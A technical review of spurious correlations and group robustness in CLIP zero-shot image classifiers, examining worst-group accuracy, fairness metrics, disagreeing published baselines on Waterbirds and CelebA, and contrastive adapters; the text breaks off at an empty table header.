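# Spurious correlations and group robustness in CLIP zero-shot classifiers

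## How CLIP classifies without training, and how its errors are counted by group

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of computer-vision models that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class, scores the picture against each description, and picks the class with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody has to train the model on those classes. The design is now widely used, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models of this general type.

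These classifiers can score well on average and still fail badly on particular kinds of picture. The standard example is a waterbird photographed on land. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier that relies on water to recognize them makes mistakes when the bird is standing in a forest. Researchers call a correlation spurious when it holds in some data without defining the class. They call a classifier group-robust when its accuracy holds up on pictures where the correlation fails. Other researchers study social bias in the same models, meaning how outputs depend on the gender, race or age of the people shown. They share some datasets and a few methods with robustness researchers, but mostly count errors differently.

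### Contrastive pretraining

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset. The accompanying text is the only supervision, since no one sorted the images into classes.

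The model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and both encoders' vectors have the same number of entries so they can be compared directly. Training starts from random weights and uses batches of N = 32,768 image-text pairs. The encoders embed every image and text in the batch, and the training code scales each embedding to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing every image with every text gives an N × N grid of similarities, where the N diagonal entries are for real pairs and the other N² − N are for mismatched ones.

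Write $u_i$ for the scaled embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for that of text $j$. The training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when image $i$ matches its own text better than any other text in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when text $i$ matches its own image better than any other image. The temperature $\tau$, which is also learned during training, controls how sharply the loss penalises wrong pairs that score close to the true one. The training is called "contrastive" because the model learns to distinguish the true partner from the others in the batch. Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but abandoned that approach because the model learned too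 slowly. In their comparison, switching a simple word-predicting baseline to the contrastive objective made it four times as efficient at learning to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories.

CLIP can lower its training loss by using anything in a picture that helps pick out the correct caption. If pictures captioned "duck" usually contain a pond, the pond helps, and the loss does not distinguish the bird from the water.

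### The zero-shot rule

To classify with a trained model, one writes a class prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $t_c$ the prompt for class $c$. The predicted class for an image $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\cdot\frac{g(t_c)}{\lVert g(t_c)\rVert}$$

CLIP scales the image and prompt embeddings to length one, takes the cosine similarity of the image with each prompt, and chooses the class with the highest score. If a photograph scores 0.27 against the waterbird prompt and 0.25 against the landbird prompt, CLIP outputs "waterbird". Only the order of the scores matters, so a small contribution from the background can change the answer.

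Radford and colleagues point out that a CLIP zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled examples, so changing the wording of the prompts changes the classifier. On ImageNet, replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. One can also try to repair a zero-shot classifier using text alone.

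### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the gap

Most work on CLIP's group failures defines groups as in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which predates CLIP. That paper labels each image with a class (waterbird or landbird) and one spurious attribute (water or land background). A group is the set of images that share both labels. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, and another two-valued attribute would make eight.

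The counts below are invented. They describe a classifier that most people would call good if they saw only the bottom row.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 209 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Landbird on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| All images | 1,000 | 944 | 94.4% |

Average accuracy is 94.4%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group figures, here 35%. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, 59.4 percentage points. With $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ for the accuracy on group $g$ and $w_g$ for the weight of that group in the average,

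$$\text{average}=\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{worst-group}=\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{gap}=\text{average}-\text{worst-group}$$

The failing group holds only 20 images in 1,000. If the classifier got every one of them wrong, the average would still be 93.7%.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends on how the average weights the groups. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, the same classifier's average drops to 74.5% and the gap shrinks to 39.5 points, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged and worst-group accuracy stays at 35%. For Waterbirds, the bird benchmark they built, Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training data, not the test data. Anyone comparing gaps across papers therefore has to check which weights each paper used.

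Accuracy estimates are also noisy for small groups. In a group of 20 images, each image accounts for five points of accuracy, and the standard error on an accuracy of 35% is about 11 points. Because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the measured group accuracies, it also tends to fall somewhat below its true value.

A small gap doesn't by itself show that a classifier is good. A coin flip is about 50% accurate in every group, so its gap is near zero and its worst-group accuracy is higher than that of the classifier in the table.

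Worst-group accuracy alone also does not show why a classifier fails. In the table, accuracy on waterbirds falls from 95% to 35% when the background changes from water to land, which suggests that the background causes the errors. If the two waterbird accuracies were instead 36% and 35%, the background would hardly matter. The prompt would be a more likely cause, with "waterbird" scoring too low against images of waterbirds on any background, and a better word might fix it. Worst-group accuracy is 35% in both cases, so telling them apart requires the accuracy for every group, which many papers do not report.

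### Inherited and trained-in shortcuts

A zero-shot classifier is not trained on the task's training data, so Radford and colleagues argued that it should not be able to exploit correlations that hold only in that dataset. On seven image datasets that differ from ImageNet in style or source, zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the accuracy gap that standard ImageNet models show. But they cautioned in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation shared by the pretraining and test data, which is called an *inherited shortcut* here. For example, ducks often appear on ponds both in web photos and in benchmark images, so a model could use the pond to identify the duck.

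Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, looked for inherited shortcuts in the text embeddings. They compared the prompts for the two bird classes with prompts that describe only a background. One bird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while the other had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. Prompts for hair colour were likewise more similar to one gender than the other. These results are only suggestive. The class names "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the words "water" and "land", so some of the difference may come from spelling, and similarity between texts does not show how many images the classifier gets wrong because of it.

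A *trained-in shortcut* arises later, when someone fits a classifier to labelled data in which the groups are unequal. Zhang and Ré (2022) demonstrate this in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Zero-shot classification with one CLIP model gave 81.9% average accuracy and 74.0% worst-group accuracy. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the same frozen embeddings, raised average accuracy to 94.7% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 11.9%.

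Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images show blond men. A classifier that labelled every man "not blond" would get all of those wrong but lose less than one percentage point of average training accuracy. Ordinary training minimises average loss, so it puts little weight on these errors. The two runs used identical embeddings, so the 62-point fall must come from fitting the probe. Pretraining also contributes, since the probe could use gender only because the embeddings encode it. Sagawa and colleagues had already found the same problem in a conventionally trained network, which had 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

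In the original CLIP experiments, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's ImageNet features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other datasets fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came mainly from spurious correlations and said they had no confident answer.

Whether a shortcut is inherited from pretraining or trained in on the task data determines which remedies can work. Rebalancing the task data targets trained-in shortcuts, but it cannot change a zero-shot classifier, which uses no task data. Inherited shortcuts reach users directly because, as Sarridis and colleagues note, zero-shot use has no later stage that corrects the model for the task. A single worst-group score measured after training can reflect both kinds of shortcut, and a method that repairs damage done by a linear probe may leave the model no better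 than it was before the probe was fitted.

### How the social-bias literature counts

Researchers on social bias often study CLIP as a search engine instead of a classifier. They have it rank a collection of face photographs by similarity to a text such as "a photo of a smart person", then look at who ranks highest. Accuracy is undefined here because no photograph has a correct label for whether its subject is smart, but researchers can count how many people from each group appear in the top results.

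The usual measure is MaxSkew, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised for candidate searches at LinkedIn. Let $p_a$ be the share of demographic group $a$ among the top $k$ results and $q_a$ the share that one considers desirable. Then

$$\mathrm{MaxSkew}@k=\max_{a}\;\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

If 620 of the top 1,000 faces are men and the desired share is one half, the ratio is 1.24 for men and 0.76 for women, and MaxSkew is ln 1.24, or 0.215. A MaxSkew of zero means every group has exactly its desired share. With equal desired shares, the maximum is ln 2 (0.69) for two genders but ln 7 (1.95) for seven racial categories, so gender and race scores are not on the same scale. MaxSkew uses the natural logarithm, although a worked example by Geyik and colleagues gives ln 0.5 as −0.3, the base-ten value, instead of −0.69.

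Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) applied MaxSkew to CLIP in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*. They also tried an older association test but dropped it because small changes in wording flipped the sign of its result. On FairFace, a set of face images labelled by race, gender and age, they found gender MaxSkew between 0.185 and 0.233 for four original CLIP models. For a single query, that would mean one gender filled roughly 60 to 63 of every 100 top places. MaxSkew is still used regularly, for instance in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026).

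MaxSkew depends on two choices. The first is which queries ought to be neutral. Berg and colleagues accept that "19th century dockworker" may properly return mostly men, and call this choice a normative judgement. The second is the desired share of each group, which work on CLIP commonly sets as equal, as Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) do in *SANER*. With equal shares, a random ranking of a collection that is 70% male would score about 0.34 because of the collection's makeup alone. A random ranking of a balanced collection scores close to zero, so a model could do well on MaxSkew while being useless for search. Researchers therefore also report some measure of ordinary accuracy.

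For yes-or-no predictions there are older criteria. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the prediction, $Y$ the true label and $S$ a two-valued sensitive attribute such as gender. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=0)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=1)$$

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. And where the true label is more common in one group, a perfect predictor violates it. The bird table shows how large this second effect can be when the background is treated as the sensitive attribute. The classifier outputs "waterbird" for 81% of the pictures with water and 3% of those with land, a difference of 78 points, and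 a perfect classifier would still have a difference of 76 points.

Hardt and colleagues proposed *equal opportunity* instead, which compares only the cases whose true label is positive. The *equal opportunity difference* is the amount by which a classifier misses it:

$$\mathrm{EOD}=\left|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,S=1)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,S=0)\right|$$

A perfect classifier always scores zero, even when the label and attribute are correlated in the population (an intrinsic dependence) rather than spuriously. For the table, with "waterbird" as the positive label, the difference is 95% minus 35%, or 60 points. It excludes landbirds, so it does not reflect the drop from 98% to 70% in that class. The difference can also be small when the classifier is poor. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) tested a zero-shot classifier on a facial attribute in CelebA and found a difference of only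 5.8 points, but average accuracy was 50.5%, about what guessing would give.

| Measure | True class labels | Group or demographic labels | Ranked list | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy, gap | Yes | Yes | No | Group weights, for the gap |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | No | |
| Equal opportunity difference | Yes | Yes | No | A class to count as positive |
| MaxSkew | No | Yes | Yes | Neutral queries, desired shares, a cut-off k |

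All of these metrics require test images labelled with the attribute. Worst-group accuracy and equal opportunity difference also require true class labels, because they measure whether predictions are correct, while demographic parity and MaxSkew do not use them. A method can therefore make search results more balanced across groups without classifying any group more accurately, or raise worst-group accuracy while leaving search results as skewed as before.

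Two questions remain about any method that claims to make CLIP fairer or more robust. The first is whether a rise in worst-group accuracy means the classifier has stopped using the background, or whether it comes from another change, such as a better-worded prompt or the repair of a badly fitted probe. The second is whether the improvement holds under a different measure of bias, such as MaxSkew for a method developed on bird photographs or worst-group accuracy for one developed on faces.

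## Waterbirds and CelebA: what unmodified CLIP scores, and why reports disagree

Papers on CLIP's group failures usually test their methods on Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour, and report how much they improve worst-group accuracy over the unmodified zero-shot classifier. For one model, the published worst-group accuracies of the unmodified classifier differ by almost 20 points on Waterbirds and by 47 on CelebA. They should be the same, because OpenAI published the model's weights, everyone has access to the same test images, and the zero-shot rule has no random step.

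### The construction of the two benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues made the synthetic Waterbirds images by pasting birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of labelled bird photographs, onto backgrounds from Places, a database of scene photographs. CelebA contains roughly 200,000 real portrait photographs of celebrities. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training small classifiers on top of CLIP, lists the size of each group.

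| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |

The last test figure is a correction. Zhu and colleagues print 9,767 for both non-blond groups, but *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 19,962 test images, which leaves 7,535 for non-blond men.

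In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. In the test set, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background does not predict the class. In CelebA, only the blond class has a strong gender imbalance. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, while the non-blond people divide almost evenly. The test set keeps this imbalance, and only 0.9% of its images show blond men.

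For zero-shot scores, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land matter only when an average weights groups by training share.

### Waterbirds: the same sentence, 20 points apart

Most of these papers use ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP models, whose image encoder is a transformer that processes a picture in patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The table gives its zero-shot scores from four papers and from a fifth, *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which studies individual components of the image encoder.

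| Source | Prompt | Worst-group accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | "This is a picture of a [class]." | 25.7% | 87.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | "a type of bird, a photo of a [class]." | 26.5% | 88.2% |
| Adila and colleagues | "a [class]" | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| Yeo and colleagues | "A photo of a [class]" | 44.5% | 72.3% |
| Chuang and colleagues | "This is a picture of a [class]." | 45.3% | 84.4% |

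Prompt wording explains little of the disagreement on Waterbirds. Three different wordings give nearly the same low score. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, those scores correspond to 165, 170 and 175 correct answers out of 642. Zhang and Ré list the same prompt as Chuang and colleagues, yet their scores differ by 19.6 points. Zhang and Ré also tried several templates and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so a poor template is unlikely to explain their low score.

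Some other difference must be responsible, possibly the weights. Adila and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues both loaded their models through OpenCLIP, an open-source library that offers several sets of weights for the same architecture, trained on different web data. Adila and colleagues do not name the set they used. Yeo and colleagues also test a larger model, ViT-H/14, which OpenAI never released, so at least some of their weights came from elsewhere. That could account for their 44.5%. The result from Chuang and colleagues is harder to explain this way, and the 45.3% remains unexplained. Differences in how the code crops and resizes images could contribute, but no one has published a comparison that isolates their effect.

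Scores can also disagree within a single paper. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, Zhang and Ré report 36.6% worst-group accuracy in their main results and 49.8% in their appendix. The appendix figure is probably also a genuine zero-shot score. Both its worst-group and average accuracy match, to the decimal, their result for a method that blends a trained probe with the zero-shot classifier. They note that no blend beat pure zero-shot on Waterbirds, so the blend would have reduced to the zero-shot classifier. Their own method reaches 83.7% on this model, a gain of 47.1 points over the first baseline and 33.9 over the second. For the same model, Chuang and colleagues report 39.6% and Zhu and colleagues report 54.2%.

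The averages do not all seem to be calculated the same way either. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré's linear probe on ResNet-50 embeddings has 7.9% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy. Every group holds at least 11% of the test images, so with one group at 7.9%, a plain average over the test set could not exceed 89.8%. They must have weighted the groups differently, most likely by each group's share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did. Waterbirds on land then count for about 1% of the average. Different weights may be why Zhang and Ré's average for ResNet-50 is fifteen points above Chuang and colleagues' (92.2% and 77.3%), although their worst-group accuracies are only three points apart (36.6% and 39.6%).

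### CelebA: "dark" against "non-blond"

On CelebA the names of the classes differ between papers, and here they probably do matter. All four rows are for ViT-L/14.

| Source | Name of the class opposed to "blond hair" | Worst-group accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | "non-blond hair" | 27.0% | 85.9% |
| Zhang and Ré | not listed | 62.1% | 71.9% |
| Chuang and colleagues | "dark hair" | 72.8% | 87.6% |
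| Adila and colleagues | "dark hair" | 74.3% | 80.6% |

The two papers that refer to dark hair in their prompts report worst-group accuracies within two points of each other, while the paper that uses "non-blond hair" reports an accuracy more than 45 points lower. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern with a smaller gap, with 55.0% for Zhu and colleagues, 74.0% for Zhang and Ré, and 75.9% for Chuang and colleagues. The template probably doesn't explain why Zhu and colleagues' results differ from Zhang and Ré's, since both papers describe the blond class as a photo of a celebrity with blond hair.

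Some arithmetic shows what went wrong with "non-blond". There are 180 blond men in the test set, so accuracy on them can only move in steps of 0.56 points. A score of 72.8% fits, since it is 131 out of 180. A score of 27.0% does not, because 48 correct answers make 26.7% and 49 make 27.2%. Nor do 62.1% or 74.3%. If all four papers scored the standard test set, the worst group was blond men in at most one of them. (Adila and colleagues do list 180 as the size of CelebA's worst group, but their own score rules it out.)

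We can identify the worst group in Zhu and colleagues' results from the average accuracy. Non-blond women and non-blond men each make up more than a third of the images, so 27.0% accuracy on either would hold the average below 73%, and the reported average is 85.9%. That leaves blond women. The classifier must have called about 73% of them non-blond while getting roughly 95% of the non-blond people right, which means it seldom answered "blond" for anyone.

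A likely reason is that "non-blond hair" contains the word "blond". The two prompts would then have similar embeddings, and small differences between them would decide the answer. This is an inference from published totals, since none of these papers changes only the class name. Zhang and Ré's classifier made the opposite mistake and labeled far too many people blond. Its average of 71.9%, with no group below 62.1%, means that it got only about 67 to 74% of non-blond people right. The reason is unclear without the wording of their second prompt.

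The introduction to Zhang and Ré's paper misreports CLIP ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 6.0%. The correct figure is 74.0%, from their results table, which lists 6.0% for BREEDS Living-17. That benchmark has broad animal classes, such as "ape", whose groups are narrower kinds, such as gibbons and gorillas. Reports also disagree on the Living-17 baseline, where Zhang and Ré report 4.0% for ViT-L/14 and Zhu and colleagues report 48.0%.

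### Does zero-shot CLIP show gender bias on CelebA?

Yeo and colleagues wanted benchmarks that test inherited shortcuts, so they left out CelebA, where they say zero-shot CLIP shows no significant bias. They report no CelebA score and cite earlier work on fine-tuning CLIP.

The other four papers all report a gap between average and worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14: 6.3 points in Adila and colleagues, 9.8 in Zhang and Ré, 14.9 in Chuang and colleagues and 58.9 in Zhu and colleagues. But a gap alone does not show gender bias. A classifier that treats being a woman as a sign of blond hair should mislabel blond men as non-blond and non-blond women as blond, but do well on blond women.

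The largest gap is the weakest evidence of a gender shortcut, because the group that failed was blond women, the opposite of what such a shortcut predicts. The class name explains that failure better. The three smaller gaps are compatible with a gender shortcut. Chuang and colleagues' worst score fits blond men, a group with 180 images. The score's standard error is therefore about 3.3 points, so a gap of 14.9 points is too large to attribute to chance. In the other two papers, the worst group could be non-blond women, though the published totals do not rule out other groups.

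Yeo and colleagues were probably right to drop the benchmark for their purpose, since any inherited gender effect on hair colour classification looks modest and depends on the prompts. But the published scores are not enough to establish "no significant bias". That would require accuracy for each of the four groups, which the main results tables of these papers omit.

### What a gain over zero-shot is worth

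A reported gain is the difference between a method's score and a baseline score, and authors control both. The clearest example of the trouble this causes is the main results table in Zhu and colleagues, which includes a method by Chuang and colleagues that edits the text embeddings. The method's scores come from its original paper, but the zero-shot scores are new, so subtracting one from the other gives a different gain from the one Chuang and colleagues measured.

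| Model and benchmark | Gain in the original paper | Gain implied by the later table |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 23.5 | 42.3 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 3.3 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 34.4 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 6.3 | 27.2 |

The error does not consistently flatter the method, so no fixed discount would correct for it.

A low zero-shot baseline can also hide the harm done by training a probe. Zhang and Ré trained an ordinary linear probe on ViT-L/14 embeddings of CelebA and got 28.3% worst-group accuracy, 33.8 points below their zero-shot score of 62.1%. Zhu and colleagues reuse the 28.3% but compare it with their own zero-shot score of 27.0%, which makes the probe seem harmless.

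On Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues raise ViT-L/14 from their baseline of 27.3% to 45.2% by editing its image embeddings. Chuang and colleagues report a score within 0.1 points of 45.2% for the same model with no correction.

Gains from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. A gain within one paper is more informative if both classifiers used the same weights, images and prompts, but it still depends on the choice of prompt. Zhang and Ré picked their template using validation images with group labels, which someone with no labelled data could not do. A badly worded baseline prompt also leaves errors that are easy to fix. Starting from the "non-blond" prompt, a method could raise worst-group accuracy substantially just by making the classifier answer "blond" more often, without reducing its reliance on gender.

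## Contrastive adapters against linear probes and ordinary adapters

Zhang and Ré tried to raise CLIP's worst-group accuracy without retraining CLIP. Every classifier they trained takes CLIP's final image embeddings as input, so CLIP processes each image only once. This makes training fast, and one run of their method, contrastive adapting, took about 30 minutes on Waterbirds with one GPU. They developed it because two simpler methods, the linear probe and the ordinary adapter, sometimes had lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP.

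### When training hurts the worst group

An adapter is a small neural network that transforms an image embedding before CLIP compares it with the class prompts. The table shows worst-group accuracy for CLIP ResNet-50 on four benchmarks, with average accuracy in brackets. CIFAR-10.02 combines two collections of small photographs with the same ten classes, and each group is one class from one collection.

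| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 (92.2) | 74.0 (81.9) | 6.0 (86.7) | 39.1 (69.9) |
| Linear probe | 7.9 (93.5) | 11.9 (94.7) | 53.3 (90.8) | 51.3 (77.7) |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 (96.0) | 36.1 (94.2) | 70.7 (94.0) | 68.8 (86.0) |

On CelebA, the ordinary adapter fails in the same way as the linear probe, with average accuracy near 94% and worst-group accuracy far below zero-shot. The zero-shot classifier's worst-group accuracy of 74.0% and the probe's 11.9% are for different groups. The test set has 180 blond men, and 133 or 134 correct answers would give 73.9% or 74.4%, so the 74.0% must come from another group, and zero-shot accuracy on blond men was at least 74.4%. The probe's 11.9% is consistent with blond men, because it is the mean of three runs, and 21, 21 and 22 correct answers would give that mean and the reported standard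 deviation of 0.3.

The rare groups in Waterbirds, like the few blond men in CelebA, add little to the average training loss. Classifying by background alone would mislabel only 240 of the 4,795 training images.

Unequal group sizes do not cause the harm by themselves. In CIFAR-10.02, the largest group has 4,039 training images and the smallest has 431, yet the probe and the adapter both help. This is probably because each source collection covers the ten classes about evenly, so knowing an image's collection does not help a classifier guess its class. In Living-17, the groups are nearly equal in size, and training helps even more.

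On Waterbirds, linear probing may lower worst-group accuracy for only one model. Zhu and colleagues list linear probes for three other CLIP models, with worst-group accuracies between 56.8% and 66.5%, all well above zero-shot. The probe on ViT-L/14 also beats zero-shot, by 65.9% to 25.7%. A zero-shot classifier that already relies on the background has less worst-group accuracy to lose, and labelled birds can teach a probe what the birds look like even though the imbalance in the data reinforces its reliance on the background. On CelebA, the probe sharply lowers worst-group accuracy for both models that Zhang and Ré tested.

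### From an ordinary adapter to a contrastive one

Let $u$ be an image embedding with $D$ entries (1,024 for ResNet-50, 768 for ViT-L/14). The adapter computes

$$f(u)=W_2^{\top}\,\sigma\!\left(W_1^{\top}u\right)$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces the embedding to 128 numbers, $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result back to $D$ numbers. Zhang and Ré also add a layer between the two steps that standardises the values. The earlier CLIP-Adapter design, which *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) reviews, adds the network's output to the original embedding. Zhang and Ré tried a similar shortcut connection, found that it did not help, and left it out.

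Write $\hat f(u)$ for the output scaled to length one, $v_c$ for the scaled embedding of the prompt for class $c$, and $y$ for the true class. An ordinary adapter minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(u,y)=-\log\frac{e^{\hat f(u)\cdot v_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\hat f(u)\cdot v_c/\tau}}$$

This pulls each image towards the prompt for its class. In a two-class task, each image has just two fixed points to move towards or away from. Zhang and Ré suspected that this was too weak a signal. Across several CLIP models, they found that worst-group accuracy was higher where images of the same class but different groups had more similar embeddings. Ordinary adapters on CelebA often failed to bring those images together. Contrastive adapting therefore compares images with other images as well as with prompts:

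1. Predict a class for every training image and record which predictions are wrong.
2. Take each wrongly predicted image as an *anchor*.
3. Draw *positives* at random from the correctly predicted images of the anchor's class.
4. Find the images of other classes whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and draw *negatives* from among them.
5. Update the adapter with a contrastive loss on these sets.
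6. Update it again with cross-entropy, on data in which the mistakes in each class are repeated until they are as numerous as the correct predictions. This repetition is called upsampling.

For an anchor $u$ with a set $\mathcal P$ of $P$ positives and a set $\mathcal M$ of negatives, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(u)=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\log\frac{e^{\hat f(u)\cdot\hat f(p)/\tau'}}{e^{\hat f(u)\cdot\hat f(p)/\tau'}+\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}e^{\hat f(u)\cdot\hat f(m)/\tau'}}$$

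The contrastive loss has much the same form as CLIP's pretraining loss, with images in place of captions and its own temperature $\tau'$. It is small when the anchor is closer to its positives than to its negatives. Training therefore moves the embedding of a waterbird on land that CLIP misclassified towards those of waterbirds that CLIP classified correctly, and away from those of the landbirds it resembles.

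The cross-entropy step keeps the adapted image embeddings aligned with the prompt embeddings. When Zhang and Ré removed it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 83.7% to 60.7% for ResNet-50 and varied widely between runs.

The search for similar negatives seems to have no effect on Waterbirds. The listed setting draws negatives from the 4,096 nearest images of the other class, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so every image of the other class is included.

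### Mistakes in place of group labels

The method needs no group labels for training because it uses CLIP's mistakes as a substitute. If CLIP relies on backgrounds, it will tend to classify waterbirds on land as landbirds, but it will classify most waterbirds on water correctly. Within the waterbird class, whether a prediction matches the class label therefore roughly indicates whether the background is water or land.

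The mistakes include a share of each group equal to the classifier's error rate on that group, so the substitute works best where CLIP's error rate is highest. Zhu and colleagues checked it on the Waterbirds training set with ResNet-50. Zero-shot mistakes included 46.4% of the worst group, which made up 15.6% of all the mistakes. These percentages are consistent with 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land being among about 167 mistakes. The other 30 would count as "correct" and serve as positives alongside the majority. Just Train Twice, an older method that uses the mistakes of an ordinarily trained classifier, identified 78.6% of the worst group.

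For Waterbirds and CelebA, however, Zhang and Ré used clustering instead of zero-shot mistakes. According to their appendix, they compressed the embeddings to fewer dimensions, sorted them into as many clusters as there are classes, and used the clusters as predictions. They tried both procedures and chose clustering because it gave higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets, measured on validation images with group labels. The recall of 46.4% therefore probably describes a different substitute from the one used for the published Waterbirds score.

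Clustering may have worked better because it finds the background directly. In *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, You, Min and colleagues (2024) plotted CLIP's Waterbirds embeddings in two dimensions and found that they separated more clearly by background than by type of bird. Two clusters would then roughly match the water and land backgrounds, and the minority groups would be the waterbirds in the land cluster and the landbirds in the water cluster. Neither paper tests this explanation.

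CLIP's mistakes are a poor substitute for group labels when something other than the spurious attribute causes them. With "non-blond hair" as a class name, ViT-L/14 appears to have misclassified about 73% of blond women. Upsampling those mistakes would mostly add blond women, who already outnumber blond men 16 to one in the training data.

Inferred labels for the spurious attribute do not have to be very accurate, at least on CelebA. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained one method with random, inferred and true labels. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 68.5%, 88.7% and 89.8% respectively, even though the inferred labels were right for only half the training images in one of the four groups. On Waterbirds, the figures were 75.3%, 83.3% and 90.4%, so accuracy was about seven points lower with inferred labels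 than with true ones.

### What contrastive adapters gain, and where ordinary ones win

Zhang and Ré report means over three training runs. They used group labels only on validation images, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The table shows worst-group accuracy and includes WiSE-FT, which mixes the zero-shot classifier with the linear probe.

| | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
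|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 | 74.0 | 25.7 | 62.1 |
| Linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 | 36.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 49.8 | 85.6 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

The contrastive adapter has the highest score in every column. The disagreement over zero-shot baselines affects the size of its gains over zero-shot, but not its lead over the other trained classifiers. This lead comes with lower average accuracy. On ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter averages 6.6 points below the ordinary adapter on Waterbirds and 3.5 points below on CelebA.

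The published version of Zhang and Ré's paper evaluates the two components separately. "Guided sampling" means using the recorded mistakes to choose training images. All figures are worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
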